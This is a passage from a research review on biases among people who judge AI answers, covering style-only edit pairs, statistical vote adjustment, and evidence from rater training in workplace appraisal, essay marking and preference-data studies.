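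Expressed confidence is the hardest feature to isolate. "This drug will make you drowsy" and "this drug may make you drowsy" are different claims, and only the second is right if some patients don't get drowsy. Without an answer key, an experimenter can't tell whether raters who prefer the confident version have been misled. The experimenter can still vary the tone while keeping the stated uncertainty fixed. For example, both versions could say that about 30% of patients get drowsy, one in an authoritative voice and the other in a tentative one. This would measure the effect of sounding sure, but not of leaving out a needed "may".

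Experimenters can check whether rewriting an answer changed its claims without knowing which claims are true. For example, people who aren't judging the answers could list the claims in each version, and the experimenter could drop any pair whose lists differ. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which studies why LLM judges favour their own answers, includes a check that its rewriting barely changed the answers' meaning. Rewriting them in a more attractive or humorous style reduced the judges' preference without removing it, so the remaining preference may come from the content.

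### Using the pairs to adjust votes

Style-only edits can also provide a reference point for estimating the bias that raters share. Suppose again that raters choose the longer answer in 69% of ordinary pairs, which is 0.80 in log-odds. In style-only pairs with a similar difference in length, the same raters choose the longer version 55% of the time, which is 0.20 in log-odds. A developer would then subtract 0.20 from 0.80 and treat the remaining 0.60 as a response to content that tends to come with length. The longer answer would still win about 65% of the time after this adjustment.

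This adjustment assumes that length affects votes equally in edited and ordinary answers, and that the longer presentation itself makes an answer neither better nor worse. The second assumption can fail. In the length pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The adjustment would treat this as a bias against length and give long answers extra credit. But the raters may have been right to dislike padding, in which case the adjustment would reward it.

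Researchers have so far used edits as an anchor mainly with LLM judges. Shin and Sala used edits to identify which part of the judges' scores was due to style. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) edits 500 human-labelled pairs for each of several kinds of bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting or flattery, to test LLM judges and make them less biased. Because the labels come from human preferences, they may contain biases that the raters share.

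### Using the pairs to train raters

No published study appears to have used style-only pairs to train people who compare AI answers. The closest precedent is in essay marking, where researchers can type out a handwritten essay word for word. Russell and Tao (2004) did this with 60 eighth-grade essays in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*. They found three errors in a 3,524-word sample of the typed copies. Eight raters with ordinary training gave the handwritten versions an average of 15.30 points out of 20 and the typed versions 14.02. Interviews from an earlier study suggested that errors stand out more in type and that readers expect typed work to be more polished.

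Four other raters had the same training plus an extra session on this effect. They compared how long the same essays looked in each format and how visible the errors were, scored four essays in both formats, and discussed why their scores differed. They were also advised to keep a mental count of errors while reading. These raters averaged 15.07 for handwritten essays and 15.22 for typed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Testing for this bias does not require knowing what score an essay deserves, because identical texts should get identical scores.

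The training seems to have removed the bias towards handwriting without making the raters agree more closely with one another. The trained raters gave the same total score to 27% of handwritten and 30% of typed essays, compared with 47% and 33% for the untrained raters. The study can't show how much the practice essays contributed, since the session also included past research and general advice. With only four trained raters, it also can't show how well others would respond, and Russell and Tao ask for a larger replication.

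Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) found a smaller effect in an earlier study, *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay*. They took essays from a test of beginning teachers, typed the handwritten ones and copied the typed ones by hand. The handwritten versions scored higher on average, even when the original had been typed. The researchers then changed the readers' training to address the likely causes and repeated the experiment with new readers, and the gap shrank by about 25%.

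A trainer could show raters ten pairs of AI answers that differ only in style, then tell them how often they chose the formatted version. Ten pairs are too few to show whether one rater is biased, because someone choosing at random would pick the formatted version eight or more times in about 5% of sessions. The average over a hundred raters would be much more reliable. The practice set should also include answers with useful content removed, or raters may learn that shorter is always better. Soumik made 25 such pairs by cutting long answers to about 40% of their length, and all five LLM judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. This practice can reduce style bias and remind raters to value completeness, but it doesn't teach them to recognise false claims.

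Raters who see both versions side by side may also realise what the exercise is testing and behave differently in their normal work. Russell and Tao avoided this in their main experiments by never showing a rater the same essay twice. A developer could similarly ask some raters to compare the formatted version with an unrelated answer, and others to compare the plain version with that same answer. The difference in win rates would measure the effect of formatting. Farnum and colleagues recommended monitoring the gap throughout live scoring as well as changing the training, and hidden comparisons like these would let a developer monitor it in preference votes.

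## Rater training tested against expert scores in workplace appraisal

Hidden comparisons can show that trained raters respond less to style, but not that they choose better answers. Testing that requires scores from someone other than the trainees. Industrial psychologists have run such tests since the 1970s on people who rate employees. The raters watch someone at work, usually on videotape, and score several aspects of the performance, called dimensions. A manager who meets with a difficult employee might get 6 out of 7 for structuring the conversation and 3 for building rapport.

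### Warning raters about known errors

The older method, rater error training, teaches people to recognise common faults in ratings. One is halo, in which a single good or bad trait raises or lowers all of a person's ratings. Raters can also be lenient with everybody, avoid the ends of the scale, or judge each person against the last one they saw. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes an early form from the 1940s, in which trainers explained halo and leniency and then told raters to avoid them.

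Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975), in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, tested a workshop that included practice ratings. They randomly assigned 60 managers to the workshop, a group discussion or no training, and had them rate videotaped job candidates six months later. The workshop reduced rating errors more than the discussion did. The study did not measure whether ratings became more accurate, because researchers at the time assumed that fewer errors meant better ratings.

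Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University, tested this assumption with a version of the same workshop. The trainer told the trainees that they were about to see a very good interviewer, then showed a five-minute tape of a manager talking with a problem employee. The introduction was meant to mislead them, since experts had scored the manager well on three dimensions but below the middle of the scale on the other two. After the trainees had rated him, the trainer wrote their scores on a flipchart and asked anyone with uniformly high scores to explain them. Some were expected to answer that the trainer had called him a good interviewer, which the trainer could then use as an example of halo. The group then discussed ways to avoid it, such as looking for both strengths and weaknesses.

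The trainees then watched a second tape, of a much weaker manager, and discussed contrast and leniency. The training taught them which patterns of scores looked suspicious, but not what score a particular behaviour deserved.

### Teaching a shared standard

Frame-of-reference training tries to give all raters the same idea of what good and bad performance looks like. Pulakos called her early version rater accuracy training. It had five steps:

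1. The trainer explained that a job has several parts that need separate scores, and handed out the rating scales.
2. The trainer defined each dimension and gave examples of high, average and low performance. A manager who structures an interview well sets out the topics and guides the conversation to them. One who does it badly gives no purpose for the meeting and seems not to know the file.
3. The trainees watched a tape, looked for behaviour of this kind, and rated the manager.
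4. They compared their scores on each dimension and named the behaviour behind them. The trainer had the experts' scores and used the examples on the scale to explain how good each piece of behaviour was.
5. They repeated the exercise with a second tape.

This session and the error training both lasted 90 minutes and used the same two tapes and the same scales. Pulakos had planned seven dimensions, but in trial sessions people couldn't absorb that many in the time, so she dropped two that they found hard to apply.

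### Where the true scores come from

Psychologists compare raters' scores with "true scores", which usually come from a group of experts. Pulakos used tapes that the psychologist Borman had made with unusual care in the 1970s. Five experts first estimated how strongly the rating dimensions correlate in real managers. Borman used their estimates to generate score profiles for eight imaginary managers, including one meant to deserve 6 for rapport but only 2 for structure. He then had scripts written to match the profiles, and actors performed them.

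Fourteen other experts, half of them graduate students and half practising psychologists, watched and scored the tapes. Their agreement on each dimension was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Their average scores also correlated strongly with the profiles behind the scripts, with a median correlation of 0.93. Where the scores and profiles differed, Borman used the experts' averages, reasoning that the script or the actor had not matched the profile.

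These true scores were supported both by the design of the performances, which were made to have certain qualities, and by the experts, who then found those qualities. Other studies rely on the experts alone. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, reanalysed experiments that used tapes of real executives. The experts were three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors, who had scored the tapes independently and then agreed on a final set of scores.

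Agreement among experts doesn't rule out a shared bias. If a confident manner impresses all of them, the true scores will include that preference, and a rater who learns it will count as more accurate. Borman's experts did have one advantage over the trainees, because they studied the scripts and scales before watching the tapes.

### What each kind of training changed

Pulakos measured accuracy by the distance between a rater's scores and the experts' scores, and by the correlation between them. Suppose the experts give three managers 2, 4 and 6 for resolving conflict. One rater gives them 3, 5 and 7, and another gives them 3, 2 and 6. Both raters are off by one point on average, so they are equally accurate by distance. The first rater puts the managers in the right order and has a correlation of 1 with the experts, while the second reverses the two weaker managers and has a correlation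 of 0.72.

The experiment had 108 psychology students in four groups of 27. One group had no training, one had error training, one had accuracy training, and one had a combined session that covered the main parts of both in the same 90 minutes. All the students then rated six new tapes. In the table, extra halo is how much more strongly a rater's scores on different dimensions correlated than the experts' scores did, and extra leniency is in points on the seven-point scale. The correlations are converted from the transformed averages that Pulakos reports.

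| Training | Distance from experts | Correlation with experts | Extra halo | Extra leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

Error training removed nearly all of the extra halo but did not bring the scores significantly closer to the experts'. Accuracy training left most of the halo but produced the most accurate ratings. It reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 0.41 points, about two standard deviations among raters in the same group. That is a very large effect, but these raters took the test right after training, on the same kind of meeting they had practised with.

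Pulakos writes in her summary that error training had no effect on accuracy, but in her detailed results the error-training group did significantly better than the untrained group on the correlation measure. Practice may explain this, since the error-training group had already rated two managers on the same scales, while the untrained group was seeing the scales for the first time.

On the same measure, the combined session was significantly worse than accuracy training alone. On distance it was slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Several students in the combined group said they had spread out their scores to avoid the errors, though they would have preferred to rate some managers more evenly. Pulakos gives this as one possible explanation. Another is that the combined session covered twice as much information in the same time, and the experiment can't separate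 the two.

Accuracy training also worked on only three of the five dimensions. It helped raters score structuring the interview, resolving conflict and developing the employee, but not building rapport or motivating the employee. Pulakos suggests this is because the scales described the first three more concretely. A rater can easily see on a tape whether someone set dates to review progress, but judging whether they discussed problems "in a warm and supportive manner" depends more on the rater's taste.

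### Why fewer errors don't make ratings accurate

Suppose the experts give a manager 6 for structure and 2 for rapport, and a rater gives 4 for both. The even scores look like halo, and each is off by two points. After a warning about halo, the rater spreads the scores out but gives 2 for structure and 6 for rapport. The spread now matches the experts', but each score is off by four points. The rater learned from the warning that the scores should differ, but still had to know which one should be higher.

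Uniform scores can also be correct, since some managers are good at everything. A rater who has learned to distrust uniform scores will mark such a manager down somewhere without a reason. Stamoulis describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence in which error training made ratings less accurate. The usual explanation is that the trainees had learned a habit of giving lower and more varied scores, and applied it whether or not the performance called for it. Adjusting preference data can overcorrect in the same way if the adjustment subtracts too much.

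Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that error training reduced halo among 123 students without improving their accuracy. Murphy and Balzer (1989), in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, combined ten studies with 1,096 raters. The average correlation between measures of rating error and measures of accuracy was 0.05, close to zero. They found no conditions under which the error measures indicated accuracy, so they advised against using them to judge it.

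Frame-of-reference training may leave halo almost unchanged. In the data that Gorman and colleagues pooled from 471 students at three American universities, the average correlation between scores on different dimensions was 0.42 after frame-of-reference training and 0.39 after a control session. Someone who checked only for halo would have concluded that the training had no effect.

### Which parts of the training help

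By the 1990s, there were enough experiments to combine. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared how four kinds of training affect halo, leniency, rating accuracy and accuracy of observation. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gains seem to be largest on the correlation measure that Pulakos also used, and on measures of how accurately raters register what a person did.

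Many of these studies measure four parts of accuracy separately, as the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed in 1955. They check whether a rater gets the overall average right, puts people in the right order, knows which dimensions people tend to be good at, and recognises each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. Stamoulis found that frame-of-reference training improved all of these except the overall average.

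He had also expected the training to help raters most when their standards differed from everyone else's, which was part of the original argument for it, but the accuracy results did not show this. If that holds elsewhere, an organisation can't save much effort by training only those raters.

*Rater training: Understanding effects of training content, practice ratings, and feedback* tests the lesson content, practice and feedback separately. It criticises earlier experiments for using weak control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Compared with a more demanding control group, repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. The lesson content made raters agree with one another more but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

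In that last result, agreement between raters rose but accuracy did not. This matters to anyone without expert scores, because agreement is one of the few things they can still measure. Halo and agreement are both easy to calculate from ratings alone, but neither measure was a reliable sign that training had worked.

Training can also fail when the raters are already experts. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them assess trainees' suturing and knot tying. The training had no significant effect on the reliability or validity of their assessments, perhaps because the surgeons already shared a standard.

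Raters may get part of the benefit without a training session. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, printed the definition of each dimension on the rating form, along with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour. In a laboratory test, people who used this form were more accurate than a control group and about as accurate as people who had received frame-of-reference training. The form costs much less than training when there are many raters, but someone still has to write down what counts as good performance.

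Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from laboratories because, as Hoffman and colleagues explain, researchers can rarely obtain true scores elsewhere. A real employee's work over a year doesn't follow a script written to show a known level of performance.

### From managers on videotape to AI answers

Essay marking is closer than job appraisal to the work of people who judge AI answers. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, randomly assigned 66 markers on a statewide writing test in Georgia to one of two forms of the training. One was a class with group discussion. In the other, markers worked through the material alone and met individually with a trainer. All of them then scored the same 50 essays, for which a committee of experts had agreed on the correct scores. Raczynski expected the class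 to do better, but the two forms were equally effective, and over 99% of the scores were within one point of the experts'. There was no untrained group, so the study can't show how much either form improved accuracy. It does suggest that frame-of-reference training for texts doesn't require a group class, which would suit developers whose raters work online.

Some rating errors disappear when raters only compare two answers. A lenient rater who adds a point to both still prefers the same one. Halo remains, because a tidy layout can make one answer's facts look more reliable than the other's. Correlation with expert scores is also more relevant to these comparisons than distance from them, since a constant shift in a rater's scores doesn't affect it. This weakens the case against warnings somewhat, because correlation is the measure on which Pulakos's error training did better than no training.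 But Borman found no improvement on a similar measure.

A bigger difference is that everything that made a manager good or bad was on the tape, and the training taught people where to look. Preference raters can learn to find the cake-pan error in the same way, but practice with other answers won't help them with the drug interaction, because they have to look it up.

The standard in workplace appraisal is also partly the employer's choice. For example, an employer can decide whether managers should start a meeting by stating its purpose, and train raters accordingly. A developer can make some similar choices about AI answers, such as how much detail a reply to a simple question should contain. Frame-of-reference training could work for these questions even though they have no independently correct answer. But other questions, such as whether two drugs interact, have factual answers that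 a developer can't choose.

Experts can also disagree about AI answers. The OpenAI researchers who trained the summary labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If the experts share a bias, training raters to match their consensus also makes the raters more alike, so the developer loses some of the differences that votes could have revealed.

A developer could get a firmer standard by adapting Borman's scripts and writing answers with known faults, as Wu and Aji did when they had GPT-4 put deliberate errors into some of its answers. Raters would then get feedback on which errors they missed. If plain and polished answers contain equally many errors, raters can learn from experience that polish doesn't indicate accuracy. This practice needs an answer key only for the training set. It assumes that the planted errors resemble those that models make, and that raters keep checking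 when nobody tells them whether they were right. Pulakos's experiment can't support the second assumption, because her raters knew that she would score them and report back in class.

The handwriting training that Russell and Tao tested may have worked because it also gave raters a known target, which was to give two copies of the same essay the same score. Raters who are warned about halo or long answers have no such target.

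Raczynski's work on essays illustrates one advantage of training over adjustment. Some testing programmes estimate how lenient each marker is and correct that marker's scores afterwards. Raczynski points out that a lenient marker may still have scored a particular essay correctly, in which case the correction makes the score wrong. A marker who has learned the standard can distinguish these essays from the others, which is impossible with an average correction.

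Raczynski's experts marked each essay independently before agreeing on a score, and he kept the independent marks. He expected ordinary markers to be less accurate on essays that had divided the experts. A developer could sort practice questions the same way before training raters. Raters can learn from feedback on questions where specialists separately reach the same verdict and can point to the passage or reference that decided it. If the specialists disagree, feedback would teach raters one side's opinion, and a higher rate of agreement afterwards would not show which side was right.

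## Instructions and training for people who judge AI answers

Most experiments on people who judge AI answers have given raters written criteria, asked them about accuracy separately from other qualities, or hired people with more education. These measures are cheaper than a training session with expert scores. Practice with feedback, which worked best on managers' ratings, seems to be the least common approach.

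### What raters miss in confident answers

An early experiment shows the problem all these measures have to solve. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident AI answers sounded and compared the errors raters reported with those the researchers found themselves. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. Some hidden instructions told the models to respond authoritatively, some to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic, and others to use simple or complex language.

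The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. Another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, such as false claims or misstatements of what the prompt said. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded, and these ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had worked.

The hidden instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and misstatements of the prompt than the researchers found. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

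The crowdworkers wrongly reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons leave out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the instruction asked for uncertainty.

The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they describe their marks as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Still, their check is better evidence of bias than the 0.68 correlation they found between assertiveness and overall quality scores. That correlation could exist without any bias, because good answers may also sound more certain.

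### What written criteria can change

A rater may vote for a wrong answer because they didn't notice the error, or because they noticed it and cared more about something else. Written criteria can help with the second problem by telling raters how much accuracy matters. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores some raters gave with the errors other raters had marked in the same answers. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

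They also report a priming effect, in which showing raters the error criteria changed their overall scores. This is evidence that instructions can change raters' judgments, but not that the judgments become more accurate. Raters who have just read a list of possible errors may look harder for false claims. They may also mark an answer down for repeating itself, or give more weight to an impression of accuracy that comes mostly from its tone.

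Instructions that lead raters to give more weight to their impression of accuracy could make things worse. Suppose being correct adds 0.2 to the log-odds that raters choose an answer, and sounding confident adds 0.3 because it makes the answer seem accurate. If the instructions persuade raters to give their impression of accuracy twice as much weight, these effects double to 0.4 and 0.6. Between answers with the same tone, the correct one now wins 60% of votes, up from 55%. But when a hesitant correct answer is compared with a confident wrong one, the correct answer wins 45%, down from 47.5%, even though the raters followed the instructions.

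Criteria can also explicitly include style. Wu and Aji expected some preference for longer answers in their experiment because their criteria included the level of detail.

What people hear beforehand can change their ratings even when it has nothing to do with the answers. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a page that described it correctly, oversold it or undersold it. Some people using GPT-3.5, for example, read that they had GPT-5. The description affected how useful and intelligent people rated the model, but the quality of the work they produced depended only on which model they really had. The gap in ratings narrowed over three tasks but did not close. The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, though it applies less to a site like *Chatbot Arena*,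 which hides the models' names until people have voted.

Detailed criteria can also work less well than a simple comparison. In *JudgmentBench*, raters either chose the better of two outputs or scored outputs against an expert-written rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality better and took a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for the rubrics. However, about two thirds of the raters' advantage over chance in the comparisons was associated with length. This isn't necessarily bias, because length and quality may be correlated in these data. We can't tell from this result which method works better when the longer answer is wrong.

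### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji also tried asking raters three questions, about accuracy, helpfulness and language, instead of the single question of which answer was better. A rater who likes detail can then reward it under helpfulness without also calling the answer accurate.

Asking GPT-4 about accuracy separately made its scores follow the severity of the errors. When asked a single question, it had given long answers with several minor errors a score of 1206 and short correct ones 1096. In its explanations, it sometimes pointed out factual errors but still preferred the flawed answer to a short correct one.

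The crowdworkers did not improve significantly, and Wu and Aji repeat this finding in the version they published in 2025. When crowdworkers judged accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major errors scored 955. With an eight-point gap, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The gap had been 33 points when crowdworkers answered the original single question.

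GPT-4 had detected many of the errors, while the crowdworkers probably hadn't. Asking about accuracy separately keeps other qualities from outweighing an error, but only if the judge has detected it. This explanation also fits the 20 better-educated raters. Their accuracy scores were close to their original overall scores, so they had apparently prioritized accuracy before being asked about it separately.

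How raters judge one quality of an answer can also affect how they judge another. To check that their raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant didn't make these answers' claims less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters still marked these answers as having more factual errors and more contradictions. This is the halo effect, which is known from workplace appraisal. The researchers suspect that raters form a first impression and then find errors to match it. They suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training might reduce the effect, but they didn't test this.

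### Practice with feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to choose by a particular rule. Their raters compared routes in a simple computer game instead of AI answers. A vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The researchers taught all the raters these values before the comparisons began.

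They then tried to make the votes follow one of two formulas. Partial return adds up the points that the vehicle collects on the part of the route shown. Regret measures how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. In the researchers' lottery example, partial return ranks winning above losing, while regret counts buying the ticket as a mistake. The table shows whether the votes moved towards each formula, compared with the votes of a group the researchers did not try to influence.

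| What raters received | People per group | Moved towards partial return | Moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the formula for each route, on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Lessons on the formula, a worked example, and practice with feedback | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, followed by votes in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | No clear change |

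The training in these experiments aimed to make people's choices match a formula, not to make them correct. It moved one group towards the partial return formula and another towards the regret formula, though the two can disagree about which route is better. Practice with feedback can therefore teach people a standard, but the trainer still has to choose a good one.

Votes that fit the formula more closely weren't always more useful. The researchers used the votes to learn the game's point values, then checked how well a player guided by those values would do. Votes from people trained on regret led to near-perfect play more often than votes from untrained people. Votes from people trained on partial return led to it less often than untrained people's votes, even though they fit the formula better. The researchers attribute this to a limit of partial-return votes, which don't determine the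 point values well enough.

Rewording the question was the easiest change to make, and its effect was the least predictable. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved votes slightly towards partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked which route people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would vote based on a third formula, the expected final score. The votes moved significantly towards regret instead. A developer who replaces "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer is more accurate?" would likewise have to check how the new wording changes raters' choices.

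### Hiring raters who know more

If raters miss errors, a developer can recruit people who notice them. Wu and Aji's 20 better-educated raters all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, though not necessarily in a field related to the questions. They favored longer answers less than the crowdworkers, GPT-4 or Claude did.

The better-educated raters also rejected obvious errors more reliably than the crowdworkers, but this advantage seems to disappear when the error is small, such as an invented name or a wrong number. Their choices gave long answers with one minor error a score of 1137 and short correct answers a score of 1029, so the long, flawed answer would be preferred about 65% of the time. The crowdworkers' scores of 1074 and 970 imply almost the same rate. Some readers might reasonably accept one small mistake in exchange for twice as much detail. The scores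 are imprecise, since each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the better-educated raters' comparisons.

MultiPref, a set of votes that Miranda and colleagues described in 2025, provides a larger comparison. It covers 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers from a pool of 227 people. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each expert has a graduate degree in the relevant field. The dataset also records which rater cast each vote, so Ferrara and colleagues could use it to test their correction for individual bias.

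In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how closely each group's votes followed particular traits. A language model labelled which answer in each pair was more verbose, more structured and so on. The measure is 0 if the votes are unrelated to a trait and 1 if raters always choose the answer that has more of it. The table gives two figures for each group because the researchers split its votes into two sets.

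| Trait | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts show slightly weaker preferences for verbosity and structure than crowdworkers do, and almost the same preference for bold and italics. If every pair had a clear winner and a clearly more verbose answer, 0.37 would mean that crowdworkers chose the more verbose answer in about 68% of pairs, and 0.31 would mean that experts chose it in about 66%. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.02, so the difference for verbosity is probably real, but the difference for structure is less certain.

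Both groups judged the same pairs, so the difference between them can't come from the answers. Experts may have less style bias, or they may have the same bias but recognise more errors in long answers, so that correctness affects their votes more. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers follow simpler rules of thumb. The measure also falls when fewer pairs have a clear choice, so more frequent ties among experts could explain some of the gap. These votes don't show whether the experts' remaining preference for length is a mistake.

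Developers can also select raters with a test. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, gave 50 people with at least a bachelor's degree ten pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart, and hired 16 who judged at least nine pairs correctly. The raters also received guidelines with two worked examples.

These raters chose the shorter answer more often than the longer one (53.2% of votes against 43.1%). The gap was wider for factual questions without a source text, where they chose the shorter answer 61.6% of the time and the longer one 33.3%. The longer answer did better when the task was to combine several documents. These differences are consistent with raters considering what each task needed.

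We can't attribute the result to the selection test, though, because Lyu and colleagues had no unselected group for comparison. They had also chosen the answers so that half were longer than those of a fixed comparison model and half were shorter. That choice, or the models that wrote the answers, could explain the result. And a test with easy pairs identifies people who pay attention, but they may still be unable to find an error in a fluent paragraph.

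### The trial that nobody seems to have run

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained raters specifically to resist confident wrong answers, and none of the studies above compares training with statistical adjustment on the same pairs of answers. Hosking and colleagues propose a pool of trained and motivated raters as a partial remedy, but that remains a suggestion.

Such a trial would need pairs of answers for which the researchers, but not the raters, know which answer is correct. Half the raters would get training. The researchers would adjust the untrained raters' votes for expressed confidence, then compare how often the adjusted votes and the trained raters' votes picked the correct answer. They would also need to measure how often each set of votes picked a confident wrong answer, because overall accuracy can hide this.

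The model from the earlier sections shows why. Suppose that, for untrained raters, being correct adds 0.5 to the log-odds that an answer wins, and sounding more confident adds 0.8. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other sounds more confident. The table shows how often the correct answer would win after different corrections, assuming that the adjustment removes the bias exactly.

| Correction | Effect of being correct | Effect of confidence | Correct answer wins when the wrong one sounds confident | Correct answer wins when it sounds confident itself |
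|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 43% | 79% |
| Adjustment | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% |
| A warning that halves the bias | 0.5 | 0.4 | 52% | 71% |
| Training that gets raters to check claims | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% | 86% |
| The same training, then adjustment | 1.0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

If the confident answer is correct in half of the pairs, untrained raters are right 61% of the time. Adjusting the data raises accuracy only to 62%, but greatly reduces how often a confident wrong answer is preferred. Training raters to check answers raises average accuracy to 70%, but they still prefer the confident answer in 45% of the pairs where it is wrong. Combining training and adjustment works best. Warning raters improves average accuracy about as much as adjustment does, but reduces confident errors less.

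Real results could be quite different. Confidence is difficult to measure, so it is hard to adjust for exactly. The same training could also change both effects, since raters who check claims have less need to rely on tone.

### Cost and how long the effects last

Lyu and colleagues paid raters $16 an hour, and each vote took about three minutes, so a vote cost 80 cents in wages. At this rate, a 90-minute session like the one Pulakos gave her students would cost $24 per rater. The 16 raters averaged 438 votes each, so the session would add about 5 cents per vote. Wu and Aji's 377 crowdworkers averaged 14 votes each, so it would add about $1.70 per vote, roughly twice the cost of the vote itself. The trainer's time and the practice questions would cost extra.

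Checking claims may cost more than training raters to do it. If raters learn to spend five more minutes looking up claims, each vote costs another $1.33 in wages, which the developer pays for as long as the work goes on. Merely making raters wait doesn't seem to be enough to get them to check. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers couldn't submit a vote until 20 seconds had passed, and most still did little checking. Adjusting votes for length costs almost nothing per vote once the code is written.

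The studies of AI answers described here give little evidence of how long any effect lasts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected votes in the same session as the training. The descriptions that Morabito and colleagues gave people still affected their ratings after three tasks, but those tasks were also part of one session. In workplace appraisal, Latham and colleagues found fewer rating errors six months after their workshop, though they did not measure accuracy.

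Raters who judge answers every day also get tired and develop shortcuts, and new models may make errors that the training didn't cover. A developer could mix a few questions with known answers into the raters' work and check whether their accuracy falls over time. OpenAI's summary project did something similar by giving all its labellers a shared pool of comparisons.

### From questions that raters can check to those they can't

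Raters can get feedback only on questions with known answers, but developers need votes on many questions without them. Whether training helps with those questions depends on what raters learned. A rater who practises on questions about cake pan sizes may learn to calculate areas, to look for claims that can be checked, and to stop trusting headings and a confident tone. On a question about a drug interaction, calculating areas won't help, and looking for checkable claims will help only if the rater can find out whether they are true. The rater can still distrust headings and a confident tone without knowing anything about drugs, but this makes the votes less biased without making them more informative.

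This distrust can also do harm if the practice questions are unrepresentative. A trainer teaching raters about confident errors may include too many of them. Suppose the confident answer is wrong in 70% of the practice pairs, and raters learn to choose it only 30% of the time. In their normal work, the confident answer is right in 60% of pairs. If they can't check the answers and keep choosing the confident one 30% of the time, they will be right 46% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed a coin and 60% if they always picked the confident answer.

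Making tone unrelated to correctness in the practice pairs is safer. It teaches raters to ignore tone, so they lose whatever evidence tone contains but don't learn a bias in the other direction. A developer can't instead make confident answers right as often in practice as they are in the normal work, because nobody knows how often that is on questions that nobody can check.

The closest evidence on whether training transfers to a new task comes from experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. People trained in the delivery game then voted in a game with a spaceship and different point values. Training on partial return still affected their votes, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating and following the formula. The untrained group's votes also already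 matched regret fairly closely, so training had less room to improve them.

This suggests that simple rules transfer more easily than laborious ones, though each group had only ten people. The study didn't test questions that raters can't check, because the researchers taught everyone the rules and point values of the new game before they voted. Pulakos's results give some reason for doubt, because her training helped where the scales described concrete behaviour but failed for rapport and motivation, even though the trainees had practised on those too.

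Researchers could test the harder kind of transfer with questions that they can check and the raters can't. For example, they could train people on arithmetic and on claims about a supplied text, then have them compare answers about drug interactions without reference material. Pharmacists would provide the answer key, which only the researchers would see. If trained raters chose confident wrong answers less often but were no more accurate overall, the training would have reduced their bias without giving them new information. The experiment would also need pairs in which the confident answer is right, to detect raters who had simply learned to dislike confidence.

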